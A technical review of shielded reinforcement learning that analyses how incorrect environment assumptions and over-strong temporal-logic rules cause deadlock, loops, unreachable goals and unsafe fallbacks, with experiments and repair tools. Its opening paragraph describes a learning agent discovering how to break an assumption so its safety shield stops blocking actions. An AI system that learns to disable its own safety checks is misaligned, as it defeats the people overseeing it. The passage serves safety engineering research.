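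All these examples concern synthesized controllers, which follow a fixed strategy. A shielded learning agent could learn to violate an environment assumption by trial and error. Suppose the mine pump's specification assumes that the methane detector always works, but the detector shares a circuit with the pump and cuts out when the pump is switched rapidly. The shield allows rapid switching because the assumption rules out the failure. If the shield stops blocking actions once the detector has failed, and the agent gets more reward when its actions aren't blocked, the agent will learn to switch the pump rapidly. In the two experiments below, the environment broke the assumption by itself, so they didn't test for this.

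### The mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues turned the mine pump into a learning task. They kept the two rules introduced earlier, to pump after high water and not to pump after methane, and the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. That assumption held in the agents' training environment but not in the evaluation environment.

Water flows in at 0, 0.5 or 2 units per step, and each step of pumping lowers the level by 6 units. The level counts as high at 10 units. The agent loses points for using electricity, whose price switches between 1 and 4, and for turning the pump on or off. It also loses 1 point for each step of high water. There is no penalty for pumping while methane is present, so the agent can learn to avoid it only through a shield.

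The learning agents were deep Q-networks, trained for 200,000 steps with 10 random seeds and evaluated over 20 episodes. An episode counted as a success only if the pump was off after every step with methane and ran after every step with high water and no methane. The researchers also tested two controllers that did not learn, one synthesized from the original specification and one from a repaired version.

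| Controller | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, original specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 | – |
| Fixed, repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 | – |
| Agent without a shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 | – |
| Agent, high-water rule only | 0.00 | 0.00 | −669 | 0.01 |
| Agent, methane rule only | 0.00 | 0.00 | −814 | 0.40 |
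| Agent, both rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 | 0.40 |
| Agent, adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 | 0.19 |

(The paper's list of shields describes the two single-rule shields the other way round. Its results discussion and its counts of which agent obeyed which rule support the assignment in this table. So does the override rate of 0.40, because the simulation's probabilities put methane in the mine 40% of the time.)

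The success rate of the shield with both rules fell from 100% to 0%, although its rules had not changed. When methane and high water coincided, no action satisfied both rules, and this shield then allowed whatever action the agent chose. The agents obeyed the high-water rule and broke the methane rule in every deployment episode, so they evidently pumped. They spent 99% of their time in states where the rules did not conflict, but a single step of pumping in methane makes an episode a failure. In a real mine, one such step might cause an explosion.

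The adaptive shield starts with the same two rules and watches for violations of the assumption. The first time high water and methane occur together, a repair algorithm drops the assumption and limits the high-water rule to times without methane, and the software computes a new shield. The rules leave one step between the observation and the pump's response, so the new shield can be in place before the pump has to respond. The algorithm kept the methane rule because the researchers considered pumping in methane the greater danger. The adaptive shield's reward was 18 points lower than that of the shield with both rules, but the standard errors were 7 and 10, so the difference may be due to chance.

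The repaired fixed controller was just as safe as the agent with the adaptive shield, but its costs were a third higher. The fixed controller runs the pump only when the rule requires it, while the shielded agent may also pump early, for example when electricity is cheap. Even a correct specification can therefore lead to high costs if the controller is limited to one of the strategies it allows.

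Enforcing only the high-water rule changed almost nothing. The agent already loses points for high water, so the shield rarely had to correct it, and the agent kept running the pump when methane was present. Agents shielded with only the methane rule earned 49 points less than those with the adaptive shield. This is more surprising, because the methane-only shield allows everything that the repaired specification allows, so the best achievable reward under it cannot be lower. The agents probably earned less because they learned more slowly. Georgescu and colleagues observed that agents made to pump at high water learned faster, because in this task the rule requires behavior that the reward also encourages.

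They also tested two methods that limit violations on average instead of blocking actions: constrained policy optimization, and a version of proximal policy optimization that adjusts the penalty as it learns. In training, both almost always stayed in conflict-free states. In deployment, they obeyed the high-water rule in at most 1% of episodes. Meeting a limit on average in one environment doesn't guarantee that a policy will meet it in another.

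### Seaquest

The second experiment used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The rule was that the submarine must never run out. A full tank holds 64 units, and the shield's abstraction included the false assumption that the submarine uses one unit per step under water. In the evaluation, consumption doubled once 48 units were left.

The sea is 92 units deep and the submarine moves 4 units per step, so a trip to the bottom and back takes 46 steps. At the assumed rate, 64 units are more than enough. At the real rate, the first 16 units last 16 steps and the other 48 last 24, a total of 40 steps, so a submarine that dives to the bottom can't return in time.

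Georgescu and colleagues trained agents on the screen images for up to 10 million steps, with 5 random seeds, and compared four shields. The naive shield uses only the oxygen level, so it is more cautious than necessary in shallow water. The static shield also uses the depth. A third shield allows for the higher consumption rate from the start, and the adaptive shield switches to that rate after observing it.

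| Agent | Reward in training | Success in training | Reward in deployment | Success in deployment | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 142 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.00 | – |
| Naive shield | 377 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Static shield | 224 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Shield repaired in advance | 262 | 1.00 | 76 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive shield | 225 | 1.00 | 59 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The static shield failed in every deployment episode. Under its assumption, a submarine at the bottom can wait until about 24 units of oxygen are left, because the ascent takes 23 steps. At the doubled rate, 24 units last only 12 steps, so the submarine runs out about halfway up. The naive shield intervened more than twice as often, but its extra caution was unrelated to the error in the assumption and saved only about 1% of episodes.

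In training, agents with the naive shield earned the most reward, even though that shield was more restrictive than the static one. As with the mine pump, a more restrictive shield went together with better learning.

Even with the successful shields, agents lost most of their reward in deployment. The game is harder with less oxygen, and Georgescu and colleagues suspect that the agents had memorised routes that no longer worked. Part of the task had also become impossible, so the repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of the four levels.

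The two constrained-learning methods did better here than in the mine. Georgescu and colleagues write that only the repaired and adaptive shields maintained the oxygen rule, but in their diagnostics both methods had oxygen 100% of the time in both training and deployment. That measure is lenient, since the unshielded agent scored 98% on it and an agent that hardly ever dived would score 100%.

The adaptive shield's perfect record also depends on when the assumption failed. With 48 units left, the submarine has 24 steps at the doubled rate, and it needs at most 23 to reach the surface from any depth. If consumption had doubled when the submarine was at the bottom with 24 units left, no sequence of actions would have brought it up in time, even if the shield had detected the change at once and computed a correct new specification.

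## Over-strong formulas: blocked goals, deadlock and loops

In the mildest case, a formula that forbids too much makes the agent take a longer route. In worse cases, the agent has no route to its goal, repeats the same few moves, or reaches a state in which the shield allows no action. Having no allowed action can also be dangerous, because the system still has to do something at the next time step.

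### A longer route

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares three shields for training a delivery drone to fly over a grid where the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. The shields limited the risk of hitting a building within 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Under the 3% and 5% limits, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. Under the 0% limit, it flew all the way around the buildings and earned less reward.

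The zero-risk shield blocks the gap because it allows no chance of a crash, however small. If a crash requires two gusts in a row, its probability is 0.05² = 0.25%, which is well within a 3% limit but above zero. In another of the review's grids, the losing cells extend up to three steps from the buildings.

The detour is an error only if the designers would have accepted some risk. The error is then in the risk threshold, not the formula, because all three shields enforce the same rule against crashing.

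### An unreachable goal

When there is no way round, a shield can cut the agent off from its goal. Imagine an office robot that carries files along a corridor of five cells. Cell 1 is the mailroom, cell 4 is in front of a fire door, and cell 5 is the office. At each step the robot observes whether anybody is within reach, and then stays where it is or moves one cell forward or back. It has two safety rules:

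| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(person → stay) | The robot doesn't move while somebody is within reach |
| G(firedoor → ¬stay) | The robot never stands still in front of the fire door |

The designers wrote the second rule to keep the robot from parking in front of the door. They would have accepted a short wait while somebody walks past, but the formula makes no such exception, so it is stronger than intended. In cell 4 the two rules can conflict:

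| In cell 4 | Robot stays | Robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody within reach | breaks the fire-door rule | breaks no rule |
| Somebody within reach | breaks the fire-door rule | breaks the person rule |

Whether these rules are compatible depends on who chooses what. As Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a formula is satisfiable if some behaviour of the environment and the agent together makes it true. It is realizable if the agent can make it true whatever the environment does. For a single step in cell 4, the two conditions are:

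- Satisfiable: for some observation, some action obeys both rules.
- Realizable: for every observation, some action obeys both rules.

The rules are satisfiable in cell 4 because the robot can move on when nobody is in the way, but they are not realizable because somebody might be in the way. An engineer who only checks whether the rules contradict each other will miss this problem.

Over many steps, the robot can avoid the conflict by never entering cell 4, so the two rules are realizable from the mailroom. Synthesis marks cell 4 as losing in its first round, because every action there breaks a rule after the observation "somebody within reach". The second round marks no more cells, because the robot can always stay in cell 3. The winning region is therefore cells 1, 2, 3 and 5. It includes the office because a robot already there can stay for ever. But the shield blocks the step from cell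 3 to cell 4, which is on the only path to the office, so no file ever arrives.

This shield has both properties that Alshiekh and colleagues proved. The robot never breaks a rule and always has an allowed action. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because in a building where people may walk past, entering cell 4 could lead to a violation that the robot can't prevent. But neither theorem covers whether the robot reaches the office. The safety log would contain no violations and, once the robot had learned to stop trying to move forward, no overrides.

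If the building had a second corridor without a fire door, the same two rules would only make the robot take a detour. The harm from an over-strong rule therefore depends on the map as well as the formula.

### Going back and forth

A robot's behaviour in front of a blocked path depends partly on which action the shield substitutes. In the original construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, a post-shield replaces a forbidden action with a fixed, arbitrarily chosen allowed one. If the office robot always tries to go forward and the replacement in cell 3 is "back", the robot moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 for ever. If the replacement is "stay", it never leaves cell 3.

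Such loops can occur even where a detour exists. If the policy, shield and environment are all deterministic, each situation always leads to the same next one, so a robot that returns to an earlier situation will repeat the same cycle forever. (A situation here includes the contents of any memory the policy or shield has.) An agent that trains with the shield can learn to take the detour, but one shielded only after training can't.

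Kim and colleagues tested agents of the second kind. Their simulated robot has to reach a target without a map. It receives its own position, the target's position and 23 lidar readings, which give the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions. At each step it chooses how far to turn and how far to drive. The start, the target and the obstacles change in every episode.

The collision rules limit both choices. For example, the robot may not turn right if any reading is below a threshold computed for the largest possible right turn. This rule is stronger than collision avoidance requires, because it also forbids small turns that would have missed the obstacle. A matching rule covers left turns. In a narrow gap where both rules apply, the robot can only drive straight forward or back, which makes oscillation likely.

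To stop oscillation, Kim and colleagues added a rule against loops. The shield divides the robot's poses (position and orientation) and its actions into cells, stores the most recent pairs of pose cell and action cell, and forbids the robot from repeating them. A run that ends in such a repetition is a bad prefix, so this is a safety rule and a shield can enforce it, unlike the requirement that the robot eventually reach its target.

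The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its target. In the last column, the shield also picks the allowed action whose turn is closest to the turn the agent chose. The final row repeats the first expert agent without its lidar data, though the shield still had that data.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, closest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
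| Expert A | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Expert B | 88% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Moderate A | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Moderate B | 85% | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Expert A without lidar | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |

Without a shield, the agent that lacked lidar collided in 78% of its runs. The collision rules reduced collisions to zero but raised its success rate only to 40%. It ran out of time in the remaining 60% of runs, which Kim and colleagues attribute to oscillation. Adding the loop rule cut timeouts to about 52%, and choosing the closest action cut them to about 30%. The collision rate was 1% in both settings because some obstacles lay between the lidar beams.

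Choosing the closest action added 22 points for the agent without lidar, three times as much as the loop rule, although Kim and colleagues call its effect small. It was small for the four agents with lidar. The formula was the same in both cases, so many of the timeouts came from how the shield replaced actions rather than from what it forbade.

For the agents with lidar, the loop rule added two or three points, which is no more than the typical variation between repetitions of the experiment, but all four changed in the same direction.

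An added rule can't raise the best achievable success rate, but it can help a policy that is far from the best by removing the option that keeps it stuck. These agents had learned without a shield, so they had plenty of room for such an improvement.

A collision rule doesn't always cause loops. In a second experiment, four agents had to cross an open area while keeping a minimum distance from one another. They succeeded in 93% to 97% of runs with a shield, compared with 53% to 66% without one, and the shielded agents never came too close. The open space probably left them room to go around one another.

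### No allowed action

The loop rule can also trap the robot. Kim and colleagues first describe a stricter version for a robot on a line, which forbids it to re-enter any region it has visited in the last i steps. If the line has two ends and the robot moves at most one region per step, then with i = 2 it can neither stay where it is nor turn back. It must keep going in the same direction until it reaches an end of the line, where the rule forbids every action.

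The version they tested forbids only repeated actions, but it fails in a similar way if its settings are too coarse. They ran 500 episodes for each of nine settings and counted those in which the shield found no allowed action:

| Remembered steps | Action grid size 3 | Action grid size 5 | Action grid size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A coarser grid forbids more actions, because every action in the same cell as a remembered one counts as a repetition. With a memory of one step, the loop rule can exclude only one cell, so in those 31 episodes the collision rules must have excluded all the others. In the worst case, with a memory of 100 steps and the coarsest grid, the robot got stuck in 67% of episodes.

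The setting with 100 remembered steps and a grid size of 30 produced no failures, but the formal check showed that it is unrealizable. A hundred remembered actions can cover every cell that the collision rules leave open. Testing can easily miss such a case, because even after 500 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% per episode at the 95% confidence level.

The formal check can err in the other direction. It treats the shield's memory as something the environment controls, so it also considers memory contents that no real run would produce. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may be overly cautious, since a shielded agent may never reach some of the states that fail the check. The verdict on this setting therefore means that nobody has ruled out a deadlock, not that one will occur. For the navigation results above they used a setting that passed,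 apparently 13 remembered steps and a grid size of 30. (The text of the paper gives these two numbers in the opposite order from its table.)

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a more general condition for shields that tolerate some risk and have only estimates of the transition probabilities. They call a shield non-blocking if it meets two requirements:

1. At the start, the shield allows at least one choice.
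2. Every choice the shield allows leads, with probability 1, to a situation in which it again allows at least one. This must hold for all transition probabilities within the estimated ranges.

By induction, an agent that makes only allowed choices then never gets stuck. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this argument to prove that every non-blocking shield is realizable, meaning that after any series of allowed choices the agent can keep making allowed choices forever. A realizable shield need not be non-blocking, because the second requirement also covers situations the agent can never reach. A shield that violates the requirement only in those situations never leaves the agent without a choice.

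In the office corridor, a simple shield that checks the two rules one step at a time would let the robot enter cell 4. If somebody then came within reach, the shield would allow no action, which violates the second requirement. The synthesized shield is non-blocking because it forbids the step into cell 4, but this also makes the office unreachable, so a shield that prevents deadlock can still prevent all useful work.

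The shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose meets the condition through its risk budgets. For every state, their algorithm computes an upper bound on the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible. The agent must give each possible next state a budget no lower than this bound, so the shield permits at least the safest action in every state the agent reaches.

No such shield exists if the bound for the starting state already exceeds the tolerated risk. This happened in a slippery version of Pacman when there were too few samples. With the estimation method used there, a 95% confidence interval for an action's probability of harm still extends to 31% after 10 harmless trials, and to 0.4% after 1,000. The intervals in the experiment were even wider, because all of them had to be correct at once. The excess caution here comes from uncertainty in the model, and the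 formula may be exactly as intended.

### What the system does when nothing is allowed

A classical shield computed by synthesis never runs out of actions as long as the environment fits the abstraction. Other shields may, and the designers then need a fallback. The need is visible in the formula for a shielded policy. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) starts from an agent that chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Let S(s, a) be 1 if the shield allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. The shielded agent then chooses a with probability

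π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z, where Z = Σ π(a′ | s) · S(s, a′), summing over all actions a′

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of the allowed actions add up to 1. If the shield allows no actions, Z is zero and the fraction is undefined, so the paper adds a default policy.

Designers have at least five options. The table applies them to an office robot that has entered cell 4 and finds somebody within reach:

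| Response | What the robot does | When the response fails |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stays, breaking the fire-door rule | Standing still is dangerous, as on a railway crossing |
| Take a default action | Whatever the designers chose, perhaps backing away slowly | The default doesn't suit the state |
| Choose the least risky action | Anything, since every action breaks the formula | All actions carry the same calculated risk |
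| Relax a rule | Stays, if the designers ranked the person rule higher | The ranking is wrong, or the new shield comes too late |
| Let the agent's action pass | Whatever the agent wants, even if it hits the person | The agent relied on the shield for safety |

Halting and default actions work best where engineers can prove in advance that they are safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the example of a train whose controller may always brake, so full braking can serve as the fallback. The review of shielding suggests braking or landing for other vehicles. Kim and colleagues object that a safe default isn't always available in complex, changing environments. For instance, a drone with a failing battery above a crowd can neither hover nor land safely.

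Choosing the least risky action works when the actions differ in risk. A drone in a storm may have no action below its 5% limit, but an action with a 6% risk is still better than one with 40%. The method fails when a violation is certain. Under the definition Heck and colleagues use, the safest actions in a state are those that keep the probability of a violation at its minimum. If that minimum is 1, every action counts as safest, and the method can't rule any of them out.

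The office robot is in this situation because its formula joins the two rules with ∧, so blocking the fire door and driving into a person count as the same violation. The shield would assign both the same risk and allow either. To tell them apart, the designers would have to give the shield separate risks or a ranking of the rules. Relaxing a rule also requires a ranking, as in the mine pump, where Georgescu and colleagues relaxed the rule to pump at high water to avoid pumping in methane.

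If a shield lets the agent's action through when no action is allowed, a rule that is too strict ends up restricting nothing. When someone is within reach in cell 4, a shield with only the person rule allows one action, "stay". Adding the fire-door rule leaves no allowed action. If the shield then lets the agent's choice through, all three actions become possible, including the two that the person rule forbids.

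Here a stronger formula produces a more permissive shield. The earlier proof showed that this can't happen with classical shields, but it doesn't cover a shield that stops enforcing its formula. The added rule removes protection in exactly the situation the designers wrote the person rule for. Something similar happened in the mine pump's deadlock states.

Such failures are easy to overlook in the logs. If no action is allowed and the shield lets the agent's action through, the step doesn't count towards the override rate because the shield replaced nothing. Engineers would have to record separately how often the set of allowed actions was empty.

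A shield may also lack an answer because it is still computing. Kim and colleagues' shield searches for the safe action closest to the agent's choice. If it finds none within a time limit, it uses another safe action from a simpler solver. This fallback obeys every rule only because the designers checked beforehand that a safe action always exists. Kim and colleagues list guaranteeing an answer in real time as an open problem.

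### Keeping the goal reachable

Designers can avoid a shield like the one in the office corridor by requiring that the goal stay reachable. This idea is older than shielding and comes from supervisory control, a branch of engineering that studies how a supervisor can keep a machine within limits by disabling some of its actions. Engineers mark certain states, such as "file delivered". Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* that a controlled system is non-blocking if a marked state is reachable from every state it can enter. It is live if it actually returns to a marked state infinitely often.

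Unfortunately, this meaning of "non-blocking" differs from that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The two conditions and liveness compare as follows:

| Condition | What it excludes | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always has an allowed action | Deadlock | A shield that blocks every path to the goal |
| The goal stays reachable | States from which no path leads to the goal | An agent that never takes the path |
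| The agent reaches the goal infinitely often | Endless loops that avoid the goal | Arbitrarily long delays |

If the office is the marked state, no supervisor for the corridor can be both safe and non-blocking in Claessen and colleagues' sense, because the robot has to pass through cell 4 to reach the office and the safety rules forbid it from entering that cell. Synthesis would therefore fail, and the designers would learn of the problem before deploying the robot. They would get no such warning if they computed a shield from the safety rules alone.

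A path to the goal may depend on the environment's cooperation. If the designers delete the fire-door rule, the office becomes reachable, but somebody could still stand next to the robot forever and keep it from moving. A GR(1) shield like that of Georgescu and colleagues keeps the goals achievable in every environment that satisfies the assumptions, so to use one here, the designers would have to assume that people eventually move away.

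Even if a strategy is guaranteed, the agent may not use it. A robot that shuttles between the mailroom and cell 2 can still go to the office at any time, so no single step is wrong. Georgescu and colleagues' shield can't enforce liveness goals, so they measured success in Seaquest by the oxygen rule alone.

Keeping the goal reachable is enough if the agent keeps trying every allowed action. An ε-greedy agent does this by taking a random action with probability ε at every step, but it may take a long time to reach the goal. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the office robot's policy otherwise always chooses to go back. Each step forward has a probability of 0.1/3, or 1 in 30. From the mailroom, the chance that the next four moves take the robot to the office is 1 in 810,000. If the designers turn off random exploration after training, this weak guarantee no longer holds.

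*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that does push the agent towards its goal. Many liveness formulas have no maximally permissive strategy, so the shield uses strategy templates. A template describes infinitely many winning strategies at once by recording where the agent has to make progress and which moves achieve it. Computing a template requires a map of the possible transitions but not their probabilities.

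At run time the shield changes the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. An enforcement parameter determines how strongly the shield favours moves that make progress. For example, a robot may keep passing a charging station because its other work earns more reward. If the shield makes it turn off to the station with a probability of at least 5% each time, the chance that it passes 100 times without charging is at most 0.6%. Operators can raise the parameter when the battery runs low and reduce it again afterwards.

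Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough parameter brings the expected reward as close as desired to that of the unshielded optimal policy. The proof requires that the agent can get from any state in the winning region to any other. Otherwise, a single move towards the goal might permanently cut the agent off from its best source of reward. In their demonstration, a simulated factory robot collected rewards on a grid while having to keep returning to certain cells. It visited those cells more often when the parameter was higher.

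The shield sets no deadline for the robot's arrival, and a small parameter limits the loss of reward partly by making visits rare. Designers who need a delivery by a certain time still have to write a deadline into the formula, and too short a deadline can make the formula unrealizable.

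## Finding and repairing errors in each direction

Software can find many rules that are too strong. If no shield can enforce a rule, or the agent cannot reach its goal while obeying it, the rule conflicts with something else the designers wrote down. A rule that is too weak causes no such conflict, so engineers can find it only by comparing the shield with information from outside the formula, such as a recording, a simulator or a person's judgement.

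### Conflicts between rules

The most basic test for over-strong rules is the realizability check, which is part of synthesis. It covers every modelled behaviour, so it rejected the loop-rule setting that had passed 500 test episodes. But engineers can't tell from an "unrealizable" result what to change.

A minimal conflicting set narrows the search. This is a set of rules that is unrealizable as a whole but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. Engineers can find one by deleting rules in turn and leaving out for good every rule whose deletion makes no difference. The hot-water tank with a 50-second hold, which has no shield, is a good example:

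| Rule deleted | What the agent could then do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tank never runs dry | Keep the valve closed for ever | Realizable |
| The tank never fills to the brim | Keep the valve open for ever | Realizable |
| 50-second hold after opening | Fill the tank almost to the top, close the valve for 50 seconds, repeat | Realizable |
| 50-second hold after closing | Nothing that helps, since opening can still add 100 litres | Unrealizable |

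The conflict is therefore among the first three rules. Logic can't show which of them is wrong, or whether the company needs a bigger tank.

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses conflicting sets to correct formulas written by small language models. The tool checks whether any behaviour satisfies all the formulas together. If none does, it shows a small conflicting set to the engineer and returns it to the model, which tries again. Because the tool tests only satisfiability, it would accept the office robot's two rules, which conflict only when somebody is within reach at the fire door.

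### Strategies that defeat the agent

If a safety specification is unrealizable, the environment has a strategy that forces a violation. For the tank with the 50-second hold, the environment lets 2 litres per second in and none out while the valve is open, and drains 1 litre per second while it is closed.

The full strategy is often too large to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, therefore search for the shortest sequence of moves that forces a violation. In their main example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the system answers with an integer y. Two rules apply at every step:

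- If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y must be smaller than x at the same step.

The environment wins by choosing x = 1 and then x = 2. The first choice requires y > 1 at the second step, and the second requires y < 2 at that step. No integer satisfies both, whatever the system chose before. If y could be a fraction, y = 1.5 would satisfy both, and the rules would be realizable. So an engineer who sees this explanation might allow fractional values of y instead of changing the rules.

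(In the paper's printed formula, the brackets after the G close too early, so the second rule applies only at the first step. Read literally, that formula is realizable: the system can answer with any y below x at first and with 2 from then on. The paper's calculations apply both rules at every step. This is the same slip as in the antenna formula.)

To find such sequences by computer, Rodríguez and colleagues make one copy of the variables for each step. Let φ₀ and φ₁ be the requirements at the first and second steps, with any requirement beyond the last step counted as fulfilled. For two steps, they ask a solver whether

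∃x₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₀ ∀y₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ φ₁)

is true. In words, do values of x exist that lead to a violation for all values of y? With one step the answer is no. With two it is yes, and the solver returns x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2.

A solution to this formula is a fixed list of moves, which Rodríguez and colleagues call an unconditional explanation. Some specifications are unrealizable only because the environment can react to the system, and finding violations of these requires changing the quantifier order to ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁, so that the environment's move x₁ can depend on the system's move y₀. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this conditional search finds a violation for every unrealizable safety formula if it covers enough steps, a guarantee that the search for fixed moves lacks.

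Both kinds of explanation can be useful for the same specification. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind, whose shield turned out to be unrealizable. A fixed list of gusts showed that the modelled wind could push the drone into an obstacle whatever it did. A conditional explanation showed the drone recovering from one gust, then crashing because of a stronger one from the opposite direction. The engineers could conclude that the model let the wind reverse unrealistically fast. They would then limit the wind in the model and keep the collision rule unchanged. This strengthens an assumption, so the new shield protects the drone only if real wind stays within the limit.

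The evaluation used eight industrial specifications, each in two versions, one with a winning strategy of the tested length and one without. It compared a direct search over numbers with a search that first translates the specification into yes-or-no variables.

| Type of search | Steps | Direct search | Search after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed moves | 100 | 16 of 16 answered, in 11 to 19 seconds | 16 of 16, in 8 to 14 seconds plus 3 to 7 for the translation |
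| Moves that react | 10 | 11 of 16, in 8 minutes to 2.2 hours | 16 of 16, in 6 to 89 minutes |
| Moves that react | 20 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Rodríguez and colleagues favour the translation, which is clearly faster for moves that react. For fixed moves, it is no faster once the translation time is included. Long searches matter in practice because a model needs 100 steps if one requirement has a deadline of 0.2 seconds and another has a deadline of 20 seconds. At that length, only the search for fixed moves is practical, and it can miss the problem. The evaluation measured running time, so it doesn't show whether engineers understand these explanations better than a full strategy.

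### Over-strong rules that pass the check

A specification can be realizable and still be much too strict. If the shield blocks every path to the goal, as in the office corridor, a reachability check like that of Conner and colleagues exposes the error.

Neither method would detect that somebody wrote a ten-second hold for the tank instead of a three-second one. Engineers can find this kind of error by replaying recordings of correct operation and checking what the shield would have blocked. The ten-second rule forbids opening the valve above 79 litres, so a recording of an operator safely opening it at 85 litres would reveal the mistake.

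### Rules that have no effect

An easy test for weak rules is to delete each rule in turn, recompute the shield and compare it with the original. If nothing changes, the rule isn't restricting the agent. The test would flag the mine's vacuous alarm rule and the faulty formula for releasing a chemical exactly once.

Some rules without effect are harmless, such as the rule against 50-litre jumps in the tank, so somebody has to check each one. The test also misses some rules that restrict the agent too little. For example, a hold rule without its G operator still has an effect during the first few seconds, so it passes.

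### Deliberate mistakes

To catch such a rule, engineers can change the formula on purpose and ask which version they meant. Software testers call this mutation. *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 set of slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds. Classical mutation makes arbitrary changes, such as replacing ∧ with ∨. Semantic mutation reproduces mistakes that people are known to make. For example, many people believe that "x U y" requires x to stop being true when y becomes true, so a semantic mutation can add that condition to a formula or remove it.

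Leaving out a G is another common mistake, so a mutation tool should produce the hold rule both with and without it. Only the version without the G allows a valve to open and close every second from the tenth second onward. An engineer who sees this behaviour and rejects it has found the error without having to spot the missing G in the formula.

The same researchers use these mutations in the LTL Tutor, a free website for learning the logic. Each wrong answer in its exercises corresponds to a misconception. The software uses a learner's choices to estimate which misconceptions they have, then picks the next questions accordingly.

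### Searching for harm

Engineers can also search directly for a harmful behaviour that the formula allows. This needs only a small change to the method of Rodríguez and colleagues. The solver now looks for values of x and y that satisfy the formula at every step and still lead to harm, so both variables get the quantifier ∃. If the tank's formula lacked the three-second hold but the model included the valve's real delay, the search would find the levels 97, 99, 101 and the overflow.

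The search needs a definition of harm that doesn't come from the formula. If engineers can write that definition in LTL, they can also add it to the formula, so the search is most useful where this is difficult. For example, a detailed simulator may show damage to a valve that the abstraction doesn't represent. Engineers could then train a second agent that earns reward for causing damage while the shield is on. If the agent succeeds, the shield has a gap, but if it fails, there may still be a gap that is hard to find.

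### Why the formula is not enough

Suppose two companies order a controller for the same water tank and supply the same formula and the same abstraction. The first company wants exactly what the formula says. The second also wants the water to stay below 60 degrees to prevent scalding, but no one wrote this down. A program that reads only the formula and the abstraction, however powerful, must give both companies the same answer because its inputs are identical. If it reports a missing rule, it is wrong about the first company, and if it reports no problem, it is wrong about the second.

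Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, trace the difficulty to synthesis itself. When engineers verify a program, they compare it with an independent description of the property it should have, and a disagreement reveals an error in one of them. Synthesis derives the program from the property, so the two are no longer independent, and a useful check needs a second source to compare with the property.

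### Letting people judge examples

A person who knows what the system should do but can't read LTL can find errors in both directions by judging example behaviours. The formula is too weak if it allows a behaviour the person rejects, and too strong if it forbids one the person accepts.

Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK that chooses the examples. It starts with several candidate formulas, usually about four, which may come from language models or mutation. Like the distinguishing queries described earlier, its examples are traces that some candidates allow and others forbid. A trace here is a short series of states that ends in a loop. The user sees two traces at a time and marks each as accepted, rejected or unsure.

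Suppose the candidate formulas for "red is on in exactly one state" include the faulty F(red ∧ X G ¬red) and the correct ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Only the faulty formula allows the trace where red is on, off, on and then off forever, so labeling this trace as unacceptable counts against the faulty formula.

PICK counts the answers as follows:

- An accepted trace gives one vote in favour to every candidate that allows it and one vote against to every candidate that forbids it.
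- A rejected trace gives one vote against to every candidate that allows it. The others get no vote in favour, so a formula can't win merely because the user disliked the alternatives.
- Two votes against eliminate a candidate.

In early trials, a single vote eliminated a candidate, and many users ended up with no candidates left. Raising the threshold to two votes made this noticeably rarer.

For the LTL study, the researchers recruited 50 crowdworkers who knew some programming and basic logic but didn't need to know LTL. The candidate formulas were the correct one and those that trained participants had written in the two earlier studies of LTL misconceptions.

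| Requirement | Candidates | Median traces judged, all users | Median, users who found the correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for ever | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Tripling the number of candidates less than doubled the number of traces needed, because each answer counts for or against every candidate. Three candidates took eight traces partly because a formula in the study also needed four votes in its favour to win.

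The crowdworkers found the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56%), compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in the earlier studies on the same requirements. The comparison favours PICK, because its users only had to recognise a formula's behaviour and the correct formula was always among the candidates, while the earlier participants had to write one. When the requirements were considered separately, only the first showed a clear improvement. The crowdworkers still failed in 44% of cases, so a safety rule shouldn't depend on one untrained reviewer.

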